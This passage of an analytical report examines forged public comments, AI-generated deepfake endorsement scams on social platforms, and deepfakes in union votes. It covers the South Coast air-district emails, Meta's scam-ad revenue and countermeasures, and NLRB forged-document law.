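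A reply is weak evidence that an office was deceived, since it may answer everything that isn't obviously mad. The student letters weren't from constituents with a grievance either, so the experiment compared two kinds of manufactured mail. It does show that by 2020 bad prose was no longer a reliable sign of AI-written mail. One legislator became suspicious of an email that began "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father", but current models would rarely make that mistake. Neither experiment needed to put a real person's name on its messages.

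### Southern California's air-quality rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district's staff estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Agenda items usually attract a handful of comments, but more than 20,000 emails opposed these rules. The board rejected them 7–5.

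Public records later showed that the emails had come through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, names Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, as the organiser. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, a leading opponent of the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid.

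The district's staff had been suspicious of the emails. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that several messages came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Another thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his agency had drafted. The shared address could be innocent, because a platform that sends mail for its users may well send it all from one account. The thank-you note is harder to explain if a resident who had followed the issue wrote it.

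Staff then asked 172 of the people named on the emails whether they had sent them. Five replied. Two said they had, and three said they knew nothing about the emails.

Three out of five sounds damning, but so small a sample supports only a very wide range. The usual exact method finds the lowest and highest true rates of disowned emails, p, that fit the result reasonably well. If X is the number of people out of five who disown their email, the two ends solve

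P(X ≥ 3 | p) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.15

P(X ≤ 3 | p) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.95

So the 95% interval runs from roughly 15% to 95%. Applied to 20,000 emails, that would be anywhere from about 3,000 to 19,000 forgeries.

Even this range assumes that the five who replied were typical of everyone named, and there is little reason to believe they were. People who find that a stranger has used their name have more reason to write back than people who clicked "send" and forgot about it. But people who had taken the trouble to email a regulator should also be more willing than most to answer one, and 167 of those contacted didn't reply. If all 167 had sent their emails, only 3 of the 172 people in the sample, or under 2%, would not have sent the emails in their names. If none of the 167 had, the figure would be 170, or 99%. The district's spokesperson was right to say that the replies did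 not allow a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

A Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four more people on the list, and all four said they had sent nothing, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, supported the rules, and nobody has described how the campaigner chose whom to call. These answers make it less likely that the first three people had simply forgotten, but they can't establish what share of the people on the list sent nothing. A random sample with 100 answers would estimate that share to within about ten percentage points. At the district's response rate, staff would have to email about 3,400 people to get that many answers, so telephoning would probably work better.

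CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, also denies that the company used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed to Takemura that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The company says these tools ask a supporter a few questions, such as how a tax increase would affect the household budget, and turn the answers into an email. A resident who reads such an email and sends it has adopted the words, much as a senator does when delivering a ghostwritten speech.

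The numbers in Clevinger's account of the campaign are plausible. He said it had approached more than half a million people from the company's database of advocates, so 20,000 messages would be a response rate of about 4%. But Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick had guaranteed its results and met its targets early. Guaranteeing a number of letters gives someone involved a reason to fabricate them if too few people respond, which is roughly what the lead generators had done in 2017.

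It is uncertain whether the emails changed the outcome. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and the rules would have passed if only two members had switched their votes. But Klink pointed out that almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules. The federal prosecutor for the region had threatened to sue, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting objected to the cost in person.

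No authority had opened a formal investigation by mid-March 2026, nine months after the vote. Later, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to open one. *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a Sierra Club press release on CleanTechnica, describes the request, though its headline overstates how certain it is that AI was used. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reported that by June the district had still not established whether AI wrote the emails and was considering a check that every commenter is human.

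### The Bay Area and Washington State

A similar dispute around San Francisco has firmer evidence of forgery. The Common Sense Coalition, a group organised by the business association Bay Area Council, used the platform Speak4 to email the regional air district's board while the board debated pollution rules. Speak4 also advertises its use of AI. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who said they had never sent the emails that carried their names. One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter." The denials establish that the problem was real, but not how common it was or whether AI wrote the text.

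Takemura writes that two county commissioners in North Carolina also replied to constituents about emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline, and the constituents had no idea what the commissioners were talking about.

The Washington State case concerned a proposed 9.9% tax on personal income above $1 million. The state's legislature lets anyone sign in online as "pro" or "con" before a committee hearing and publishes the totals. By the day before a House hearing in February 2026, more than 100,000 people had signed in against the tax. Republican lawmakers cited this record number as proof that the tax was unpopular.

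Some of those names belonged to real people who held the opposite view. State Senator Victoria Hunt, who was co-sponsoring the bill, was listed as an opponent twice. The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) also names the former congressman Derek Kilmer and Adam Glickman, a union official whose "con" sign-in arrived at 4:32 a.m. A group campaigning for the tax said it had confirmed more than 100 such cases over a weekend. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill* quotes April Berg, the committee's chair, as saying that nearly 200 people had contacted lawmakers about fake sign-ins.

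Berg also said that staff had found more than 19,000 duplicate entries, the Everett Post reported. Duplicates are poor evidence of forgery, because two people can share a name and an anxious supporter may sign in twice.

The Unmitigated Risk blog post *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026) tested whether forgery could account for the lopsided result. The blogger downloaded 123,289 sign-ins, counted each name once and removed every name that appeared only at night. About 90,400 opponents and 9,100 supporters remained. This doesn't prove that the 90,400 were genuine, because forgers could also have signed in during the day. But forgers would have needed around 81,000 distinct false names to create the gap, and the confirmed cases number in the hundreds at most. The opposition was probably real and large, with some forgeries mixed in.

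The post also claims, less convincingly, that a batch of 934 pro-tax sign-ins in one night looks manufactured. Only 13.6% of those names also appeared during the day, while the blogger's simulation predicted 86%. But the simulation drew its names from a pool that consisted mostly of daytime names, so it was bound to predict a high overlap. A real supporter who signed in once at night would have no reason to sign in again during the day.

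Wilson (2026) wrote in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* that the Washington campaign appeared to be the first driven by an AI-backed system. The public evidence for that is thin. According to GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition*, advocates of the tax pointed to names that arrived within seconds of each other. That timing suggests automation at most, because a simple script can supply the name, address and single choice needed to register as "con".

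### Checking who commented

Agencies have several ways to make forgery harder, but most don't check whether the named person consented. The Washington form already had a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, but it did not protect Hunt. Commercial services pay workers $1 to $3 per thousand puzzles solved, according to the Unmitigated Risk post, far less than the 49 cents a comment that the broadband industry paid in 2017. Planning consultants interviewed by Planning Magazine favour asking for a ZIP code, since it is quick and reveals little. That might deter a careless outsider, but a forger who has bought a mailing list already has the ZIP codes.

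An agency could test consent more directly by emailing the address on each comment and counting the comment only after the recipient clicks a link. This would have stopped the Southern California forgeries that used the victim's real email address, unless the forger had access to the inbox. It fails if the forger gives a new email address under the victim's name, and an agency can prevent this only by checking identity documents or matching names to an official register.

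Stricter checks will turn away more genuine commenters. The engagement consultant Kelly Hickler told Planning Magazine that online comments opened these proceedings to people with caring duties, shift work or disabilities, and warned that fear of data leaks discourages people from taking part. Someone who wants to criticise a powerful local employer may also have good reasons not to upload a passport. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, recommends verifying that commenters are human where feasible, with attention to accessibility and privacy, alongside more public hearings and surveys of known constituents. Surveys seem especially worthwhile because counting the messages an agency receives is a poor way to find out how many people hold a view.

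For most agencies, a sensible compromise would be to confirm every commenter's email address and to telephone a random sample when an unusual number of comments arrives. Genuine commenters would get one short call at most, and the agency could estimate the share of comments submitted without the named person's consent, which the South Coast district never did.

Legislators have so far focused on whether a machine was involved. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill from the Louisiana Republican Clay Higgins, would require federal agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments, and could post one sample with a count of the rest. The bill defines mass comments to include "substantively identical" ones, which could let agencies group letters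 that a language model has reworded. But a human worker who submitted a comment under a stranger's name would pass the check, because the bill does not require agencies to ask whether the person named agreed.

A California bill, SB 1159, has a similar weakness. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced it in February 2026, and it would let public bodies ignore AI-generated feedback by specifying that an AI system is not a "member of the public". Depending on how officials applied the rule, they might ignore a resident's own complaint because she had used a chatbot to put it into good English, but they would still count a forgery that someone typed by hand.

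### False statements and identity theft

Existing law covers some of this conduct. The federal false-statements statute makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. A forged comment to the FCC could qualify if prosecutors showed that the false name was capable of influencing the decision. The statute applies much less clearly to an email to a regional air district. Federal identity-theft law covers the use of another person's name, but only in connection with another federal offence or a state felony.

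California makes it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online without their consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud. Prosecutors in the air-quality cases would have to argue that misleading a regulator about public opinion amounts to fraud or harm. The state's 2019 bot law requires some automated accounts to disclose that they are bots, but it doesn't mention AI, and it isn't clear that an email sent through an advocacy platform counts as coming from a bot.

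Proving who knew about the forgery is probably the larger obstacle. James secured $4.4 million from three of the lead generators in 2021 and $615,000 from three more in a later settlement, according to Fox Business' *'Secret campaign' used thousands of New Yorkers' identities without consent*. Her office called the broadband group's conduct troubling and said the campaign's organisers had ignored red flags. But it found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law. A client who buys letters from a contractor without asking how the signatures were obtained is therefore fairly safe. Requiring whoever pays for a mass campaign to keep proof of each signatory's consent would close that gap, and would work equally well against forgeries made without AI.

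### Quotations that AI invents

A language model can attribute words to a real person without anyone intending it, whereas forging a comment requires someone to use another person's name deliberately. A user who asks for an article about a dispute may get a plausible quotation from one of the parties, even if that person never commented. Giving the model the source document helps, but the model may still reword or merge sentences and present the result as a direct quotation.

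The best-known early example is the court case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers relied on judicial decisions that ChatGPT had made up, with invented quotations attributed to real judges. In 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge named in the fake decisions. Those judges, unlike most people whose names appear on forged comments, therefore learned that their names had been used.

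The lawyer who used ChatGPT said he hadn't realised that it could invent cases, and the first filing may well have been an honest mistake. But both lawyers stood by the invented cases after the court had questioned whether they existed, and Castel treated this as bad faith. The same reasoning can help separate accident from deliberate use in advocacy. An organisation that publishes an invented quotation without checking it has been careless, but it can correct the record and tell the person concerned. If it keeps the quotation up after learning that it was invented, the false attribution is deliberate.

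Press officers have long drafted quotations for other people to approve, and a model can do that drafting too. But a draft that already has a name and quotation marks looks finished, so someone may release it before the person named has approved it.

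## What has happened in commercial advertising?

False attribution in commercial advertising usually takes the form of a fake endorsement, which is rare in the documented election campaigns. A political sponsor remains answerable for its ad for months, while someone selling worthless pills can open a new account whenever a platform closes the old one, and buyers only have to believe the endorsement until they have paid. Sellers have used the likenesses of celebrities, doctors and other experts, and ordinary people whose friends trust them.

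### Celebrities

In early 2025, Facebook users saw ads in which Elon Musk appeared to announce a cure for diabetes. Engadget described one version in *Facebook scammers want you to think Elon Musk can cure diabetes*. In that ad's story, the cure is a 30-second "fridge trick", and drug companies have put a $78 million bounty on Musk's head and driven him out of the country. Ahmed (2025), in *Fabricated video shows Elon Musk promoting a diabetes cure*, traced a similar video to Musk's November 2024 appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast, where he had not mentioned diabetes. The post linked to a fake Fox News page with AI-generated testimonials for a dietary supplement, which might have persuaded buyers who distrusted Musk but trusted the news channel or the supposed customers. The ads ran on scores of Facebook pages and circulated for weeks.

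The same pitch was still in use in late 2026. IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew* (2026) reported that scammers had copied the face and voice of Cuban, an American investor and television personality, to sell older people a fake diabetes cure for $294. A diabetic who stopped taking insulin because of such an ad could become seriously ill or die.

*Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads*, a 2025 investigation of Facebook's owner by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project, identified 63 scam advertisers that had spent $49 million on more than 150,000 political ads. Some used deepfakes of Donald Trump, Musk and prominent Democrats to promote government benefits that did not exist. One advertiser, the "Relief Eligibility Center", added a promise of stimulus cheques to footage of a Trump speech in the White House Rose Garden, according to AFP's *Deepfake political scam ads surge on Meta platforms*.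 It aimed the ad at people over 65 in more than 20 states. Meta disabled 35 of the advertisers' accounts, but only after they had run dozens or even hundreds of ads.

Fake endorsements do not have to be well made to work. 404 Media's *Deepfaked Celebrity Ads Promoting Medicare Scams Run Rampant on YouTube* describes "shoddy" clones of Taylor Swift, Joe Rogan, Oprah Winfrey and others in more than 1,600 videos, which together had over 195 million views. Most viewers presumably ignored them, but with that many views a scam can succeed even if very few people respond.

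### Doctors and other experts

David Taylor-Robinson, a University of Liverpool professor who specialises in children's public health, learned that he was on TikTok when a colleague emailed him on 11 August 2025. *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that someone had altered footage of his conference talk on the north-south health divide to make him appear to discuss "thermometer leg", a supposed menopause symptom in which a woman who is too hot at night sticks one leg out of bed.

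At the end of the video, the fake professor recommended a "probiotic" of plant extracts from Wellness Nest, an American supplements company. He added that "women I work with" often slept better and had fewer hot flushes within weeks. The real professor is not a menopause expert and had no such patients, so the forger had invented clinical experience as well as an endorsement.

Taylor-Robinson's university reported the videos, and TikTok replied that they broke no rules. After he and his children reported them too, TikTok restricted the videos' visibility but left them up. It banned the account permanently only after Full Fact emailed on 24 September, more than six weeks after he learned of the videos. By then the thermometer-leg video had more than 365,000 views. TikTok blamed a moderating error.

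The same account had posted eight fake videos of Duncan Selbie, a former head of the government agency Public Health England. Other accounts used the likeness of the late Michael Mosley, a British doctor and broadcaster. Experts are useful subjects for these fakes because they have authority and have often given long filmed talks, but few viewers know how they normally speak. Knowing how an expert speaks also gives only limited protection. A friend of Taylor-Robinson's said his wife was almost taken in until their daughter recognised the fake.

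Wellness Nest said the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it. But it runs an affiliate scheme that pays people for sales made through their links, and some links beside the deepfakes contained what looked like referral codes. Full Fact also found a blog explaining how to earn money from the company by making deepfakes, with advice on whom to impersonate and how to avoid detection. The company did not answer questions about the blog or whether the links had produced sales.

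If those were affiliate links, the arrangement resembled the broadband industry's use of lead generators in 2017. Wellness Nest says its terms forbid misleading claims and that it is too small to monitor affiliates around the world. But a company that pays affiliates per sale could withhold their commission until it has seen their ads.

The clearest account of harm to a buyer is in a New York Times investigation, summarised in eMarketer's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads*. An older woman with an autoimmune condition bought a moringa supplement after seeing a misleading endorsement on Facebook. She later learned that some pills were contaminated, and said her health had worsened while she was taking them. The ads investigated often featured invented doctors with fabricated credentials, so they show the danger of false medical authority in general. Using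 a real doctor's name adds to that danger, because a buyer who looks it up will find a genuine career.

### Ordinary people

In October 2024 a hacker took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force. The account soon displayed a fake employment badge with her face and a claim that she was "crypto currency certified". Later posts said she had grown rich and wanted her friends to do the same. Reuters reported her case in its investigation of Meta, which the Pulitzer Prizes reprint under the title *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

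Mike Lavery, a former army officer who had worked with her, lost C$40,000. He said he trusted her, and "because of that, my guard was down." She estimated that she and her friends reported the account more than 100 times. Meta took it down over a month after the hack, and by then at least four other military colleagues had lost money. Reuters did not say that the hacker used AI, and a stolen account and an edited picture may have been enough. With a voice clone, the hacker could also have answered a friend who called to check.

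Sellers who want a testimonial from a stranger have less reason to copy a real person, because a synthetic performer costs little and there is no real person to object. *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (Dupré, 2026) describes synthetic women crying on TikTok to promote apps, including trackers for people taking weight-loss drugs. Copying a real customer mainly makes sense if buyers know that customer or the customer has a following. This may be why reports of cloned customers are harder to find than reports of cloned doctors.

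### Why the ads pay

Horwitz tested the economics himself in November 2025 by running an ad on Facebook and Instagram that promised a 10% weekly return, which would compound to more than 14,000% a year. He told three advertising agencies that he intended to break Meta's rules, and each still set up an account for $30 or less plus a commission. Meta's software then offered ten variants of his ad, with AI-generated people of different ethnicities and new text promising "a steady weekly income". If he had authorised all ten, Meta would have shifted his money towards whichever performed best, but he ran his own version instead.

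His ads reached more than 20,000 people and brought in over three dozen inquiries. He had planned to spend about $300, so each inquiry cost at most about $8, not counting the agencies' charges. At that price, one sale of a $294 diabetes cure would pay for about 35 inquiries. This is a rough guide, because he advertised a different product and never tried to close a sale, but it suggests that a fraudster can profit even if almost everyone who responds backs out.

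Automatic testing also lets sellers make versions of an ad with several celebrities and keep the one that sells, so they don't need to guess which celebrity people will trust. In 2024 one group of advertisers spent more than £21,000 in a month on over 250 ads (about £84 each) for an investment scam with deepfakes of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, according to Which?'s *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads* (2025).

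Advertising systems then show ads to the people likely to respond. Meta's staff noted that a user who clicks on one scam ad tends to be shown more of them, because the system treats the click as a sign of interest. The Alliance for Retired Americans' *Social Media Platform Meta Made Millions from Fraudulent Medicare Ads* (2026) cites a study of 30 highly active scam accounts whose ads had an estimated 215 million views in a year, nearly three-quarters of them from people aged 65 and over. The advertisers may have chosen that age group themselves, as the maker of the Trump ad did, so it is unclear how much the software contributed to that share.

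### What Meta earned

A platform earns money when it shows an ad, whether or not the product is real. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. That total includes ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products, and most of it may not involve AI or anyone's likeness.

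Meta's staff estimated that "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, were shown 15 billion times a day and brought in about $7 billion a year, which implies about an eighth of a cent per showing. A separate document from November 2024 put revenue from scam ads with "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months. That category includes ads that falsely claim to represent a public figure, but also fake brands and other deceptions. Nobody has published the share that comes from deepfakes.

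According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated the probability of fraud at 95% or above. Below that level, Meta charged likely scammers more to win the auctions that decide which ads appear. An advertiser rated 90% likely to be committing fraud could therefore keep advertising at a higher price.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but would not give a corrected figure. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. He also said the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests scam reports had fallen and revenue had dropped slightly.

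That last point is a fair defence of the pricing policy, since a surcharge does shrink a fraudster's profits, but a weaker defence of the 95% threshold. The high threshold protects honest businesses from wrongful bans, but Meta could protect them just as well by suspending suspects until they prove who they are. Cost probably explains much of Meta's reluctance to do this. In early 2025 a manager told the team vetting advertisers that its actions could cost no more than 0.15% of revenue, though Stone denied that this was a hard limit.

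### Matching faces

Meta's main technical defence against fake celebrity endorsements is face recognition. When its systems flag an ad as a possible scam that may show a public figure, they compare the face with public figures' Facebook and Instagram profile pictures, according to Meta's *Testing new ways to combat scams*. Engadget's *Meta sues advertisers in Brazil and China over 'celeb bait' scams* reports that by 2026 the company had enrolled more than 500,000 public figures.

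The published results are encouraging but incomplete. Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024, updated July 2025) reports that face matching more than doubled the number of celebrity scam ads the company caught in testing. Without knowing how many ads got through, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the catch rate rose from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. User reports of such ads, relative to all ads shown, also fell 22% worldwide in the first half of 2025. But people report only the fakes they notice, and other measures Meta had introduced since the previous year may explain part of the drop.

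The scheme leaves out many of the people in the cases above. Selbie told Full Fact that he doesn't use social media, so he would probably have no profile picture to compare. The air force recruiter was not a public figure, and an invented doctor has no real face to match. The check covers only advertisements, but the Taylor-Robinson videos were ordinary TikTok posts with a shop link in the account's profile. Separate tools help people find their likeness in ordinary uploads. The comparison starts only once Meta suspects a scam, so a polished ad could avoid it.

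### Checking advertisers instead

Checking who is paying for an ad would help even when the person impersonated is not well known. Taiwan made platforms verify all advertisers, and its regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that such fines would exceed its total profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that scam ads impersonating someone then fell by 94%.

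In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%. The two figures are compatible because Taiwan had also built software to scan ads and a portal for reporting them. The effect of verification alone is probably nearer to Meta's figure. Meta also showed the blocked ads more often in other countries, so some of the harm moved there. This is a good reason to verify advertisers everywhere, which Meta estimated would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet" and that advertisers Meta considers verified already supply 70% of its revenue.

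European regulators have since moved towards Taiwan's position. BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026) reports that consumer groups in 13 countries flagged 893 suspected scam ads to Meta, TikTok and Google between December 2025 and March 2026. The platforms removed 243 in response, and another 185 were gone before anyone reviewed them. Meta rejected 216 of the 503 reports it received. The ads involved financial scams of all kinds, and the groups chose which ones to report, so the figures measure how platforms handle complaints, not how common deepfakes are.

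On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads. The Commission said that Meta, among other failings, had not properly assessed ads in which AI-made public figures claim to have profited from an investment. It wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, for instance by verifying advertisers. Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. Meta can still contest them.

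A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover, or about $9.9 billion based on its 2024 revenue. Meta's staff had expected penalties of up to $1 billion and noted that the company's revenue from scams would almost certainly exceed any settlement. A fine near the maximum would be larger than at least one year of that revenue.

In 2026 Meta also sued several advertisers in Brazil and China, including two Brazilians who, according to Social Media Today, had used altered images and voices of celebrities to sell fraudulent healthcare products. In the United States, three users who say they lost money have sued Meta, alleging that it helped create and target fake cryptocurrency ads (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*).

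### Counting the losses

The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the total as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, out of nearly $21 billion lost to all online crime. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that fake investments accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and that losses from all investment fraud were $8.6 billion.

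The $893 million covers not only fake endorsements but also AI-made social media profiles, forged identity documents and cloned voices of relatives begging for money. But the FBI warned that the figure could be too low, and a victim who never realised that a video was fake would have no reason to mention AI.

Larger figures often appear beside deepfake stories, but they measure broader categories of loss. Da Costa's *Mark Cuban Accuses Facebook of Running AI Deepfake Scams* cites $7.7 billion lost by Americans over 60 in 2025, which covers far more than AI cases. The FBI's $797.9 million for government impersonation likewise includes every such complaint, regardless of the technology used.

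## What has happened in union votes and workplace campaigns?

Workers vote on whether to unionize, who should lead their union and which contracts to accept, and a forger can fake support in any of these votes. The only well-documented case involving AI dates from late 2023, when someone made a deepfake of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the American actors' and broadcasters' union SAG-AFTRA. It appeared to show him urging members to reject the contract he had just negotiated.

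SAG-AFTRA had been on strike against the film and television studios for almost four months when it reached a tentative deal on 8 November. Two days later its board voted 86% to 14% to approve the deal and recommend it to members, the union announced. The AI terms were already the main point of dispute. Some members were unhappy that a ban on AI had never been up for negotiation, according to Jacobin's *In SAG-AFTRA Ratification Vote, AI Is the Biggest Source of Contention* (2023).

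Crabtree-Ireland told a U.S. Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that the video was "deceptively impressive looking, and sounding" and made false statements about the contract, though he did not list them (*Written Testimony of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland*, 2024). Fine print in the caption disclosed that it was a deepfake. He said many members never saw or read that notice, and many contacted him to ask why he opposed his own deal.

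He attributed the video to "an unknown party", and nobody seems to have identified its maker. In a 2026 interview, summarised in America's Work Force Union Podcast's *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*, he said that tens of thousands of people had seen it and that Instagram took it down after about five days. Both accounts come from the victim, who was campaigning for a law against such videos, but he was well placed to know about the messages from confused members.

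SAG-AFTRA members approved the contract by 78.33% to 21.67%, on a turnout of 38.15%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA members easily ratify new contract after actors’ strike* (2023). About 61,000 of the 160,000 members voted, so roughly 17,000 would have had to switch from "yes" to "no" to defeat the deal. The totals can't show whether the video changed any votes. Approval was slightly higher than in 2017 (76%) and 2020 (74%) and well below 2014 (92%), but those votes were on different contracts.

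The video used a trusted person's authority against his own side, much like the fake of Mauricio Macri in Buenos Aires. Its tens of thousands of views would hardly matter in a US Senate race, but they were of the same order as the number of ballots in this vote. Nobody has said how many of the viewers were members.

### A thin record

English-language reporting seems to contain no second case of an AI clone of a union officer, manager or worker being used in a strike, organising drive or officer election. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because many workplace votes involve a few dozen people, and a fake sent to a private group chat might never reach a reporter.

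Larger union elections get more scrutiny. The United Auto Workers (UAW), an American union, elected its international officers in 2026 under a court-approved settlement that provides for an independent monitor. UAW Monitor's *UAW International Officer Elections* describes two rule violations. A regional director and his assistant pressed staff not to support the director's opponent, and a union organiser posted an image of a presidential candidate bound and gagged with a rifle pointed at him. The image was a threat, but it did not attribute any statement to the candidate.

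Workplace campaigners misused people's names and faces long before AI, and the resulting disputes produced most of the law that would apply to a deepfake. Most of that law comes from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that oversees private-sector workers' votes on union representation.

### The forged-document rule

The board changed its policy on campaign lies several times. Under a 1962 decision, it overturned elections over serious misstatements. It abandoned that policy in 1977, restored it the next year and abandoned it again in *Midland National Life Insurance* (1982), which is still the governing case.

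The day before that vote, the employer had given workers a document along with their pay. It contained pictures of a closed plant and text implying that a strike by the union had closed it, but left out that the plant closed a year and a half after the strike. The employer also blamed the union for another union's failures and made the union's accounts look as if members got nothing for their money. The board let the union's defeat stand. It said it would no longer examine whether campaign statements were true, reasoning that employees are mature enough to recognise campaign propaganda and discount it. But it said it would intervene when a party used forged documents that left voters "unable to recognize propaganda for what it is".

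The board considers how a campaign message deceives workers, not whether its claims are true. An employer is allowed to mislead workers under its own name, but if it forges a letter from the union, the board may order a new election.

The federal appeals court opinion *North American Directory Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board* (Smith, 1991) sets out the test in two steps. The board first considers whether the material clearly identifies its source. If it doesn't, the board examines the material itself to decide whether voters could still recognise it as one side's propaganda.

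In 1989, the day before a union election at a Pennsylvania printing plant, workers received a forged memo on what looked like company letterhead. It revealed a vice president's salary and ended "Vote Union--on July 20th", because someone had apparently covered the "NO" in the company's usual slogan with correction fluid. The union won 38–26. The company blamed the union for the forgery, but union representatives denied responsibility.

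The court upheld the result because the memo was obviously amateurish, with the wrong typeface and no "From" line, and because workers had no reason to think the company had changed its mind overnight after fighting the union for weeks. The test is objective, so the court looked only at the memo, not at the company's sworn statements from its vice president and nine employees, most of which described confusion among the voters.

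The company had not tried to speak to its workers about the memo, because another board rule bars speeches to assembled employees in the last 24 hours before a vote. The rule, like Slovakia's quiet period before elections, makes a forgery released on the last day harder to rebut, though a company could now text a denial to all its workers.

### Would a deepfake count?

The board does not seem to have ruled on a deepfake. A ruling is unlikely to depend on whether a video counts as a "document", because the rule exists to stop voters from mistaking the source of a message, and a fake video can mislead them about that at least as well as a fake memo.

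In *National Labor Relations Board v. E.A. Sween Company*, a 2011 case over a flyer that misquoted the Supreme Court, the appeals court treated a forgery as a counterfeit, a term that also fits a voice clone well. The opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, also discusses an exception that another appeals court recognises for deception so "pervasive" and "artful" that employees cannot separate truth from untruth, even though nobody can prove a forgery. That exception could help a party whose opponent argued that the forgery rule covers only paper.

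The board would probably not overturn an election over a prominently labelled video. If the label names the sponsor, the source is clear and the test requires nothing more. A notice that says only "deepfake" doesn't identify who made the video, but it tells viewers that the person never said the words, which is most of what they need to discount it. The small print under the Crabtree-Ireland video is a harder case. The board would consider how a reasonable employee would understand the video and caption together, and the messages he received from confused members might carry as little weight as the Pennsylvania affidavits did. A copy reposted without the caption should count as unlabelled.

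An unlabelled deepfake from one of the parties would give the strongest grounds for a new election, because a good one has no visible signs of forgery, such as correction fluid or an odd typeface. The other reason for leaving the result alone in the Pennsylvania case was that nobody would believe in a sudden change of mind. That reason would still apply if a negotiator appeared to attack his own contract. But members did ask Crabtree-Ireland why he had turned against the deal, which suggests that people are readier to believe in a reversal when they seem to hear it from the person himself. A forger could also avoid the problem by faking a statement that contradicts nothing the speaker has said before, such as a plant manager's threat to close the factory if the union wins.

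If an outsider made the video, the losing side would have a much weaker case. The board will set aside an election over a third party's conduct only "in rare cases", according to the NLRB's *Election-related content*. This seems harsh on voters, since a fake misleads them equally whoever made it. But if any anonymous fake could cancel a result, a side that expected to lose could have a friend post one. A reasonable compromise would be to order a new vote over an outsider's fake only if it was convincing, reached many of the voters and appeared too late for anyone to rebut it.

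### Workers shown supporting a side

The forged-document rule protects voters from mistaking who is speaking to them. Three disputes, none involving AI, show that it does little for a worker whose face or words appear in someone else's campaign.

The Employer Handbook's *Say cheese! Thank you for supporting organized labor* describes a union flyer with photographs of eight employees around a pro-union slogan. One of them, Henriquez, had not authorised the use of his picture, which a union supporter had taken in a mall food court. The union won by three votes, and the board upheld the result 2–1. The majority accepted that the flyer implied Henriquez had agreed to appear, but it found no forgery, and nobody had shown that he opposed the union.

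The board reached the same conclusion about a flyer at Durham School Services. The employer said the flyer used workers' photos and quotes to misstate how they intended to vote, according to Midpage's *Durham School Services, LP v. NLRB*. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the board's decision, according to Justia's *Durham School Services, LP v. NLRB* (2016).

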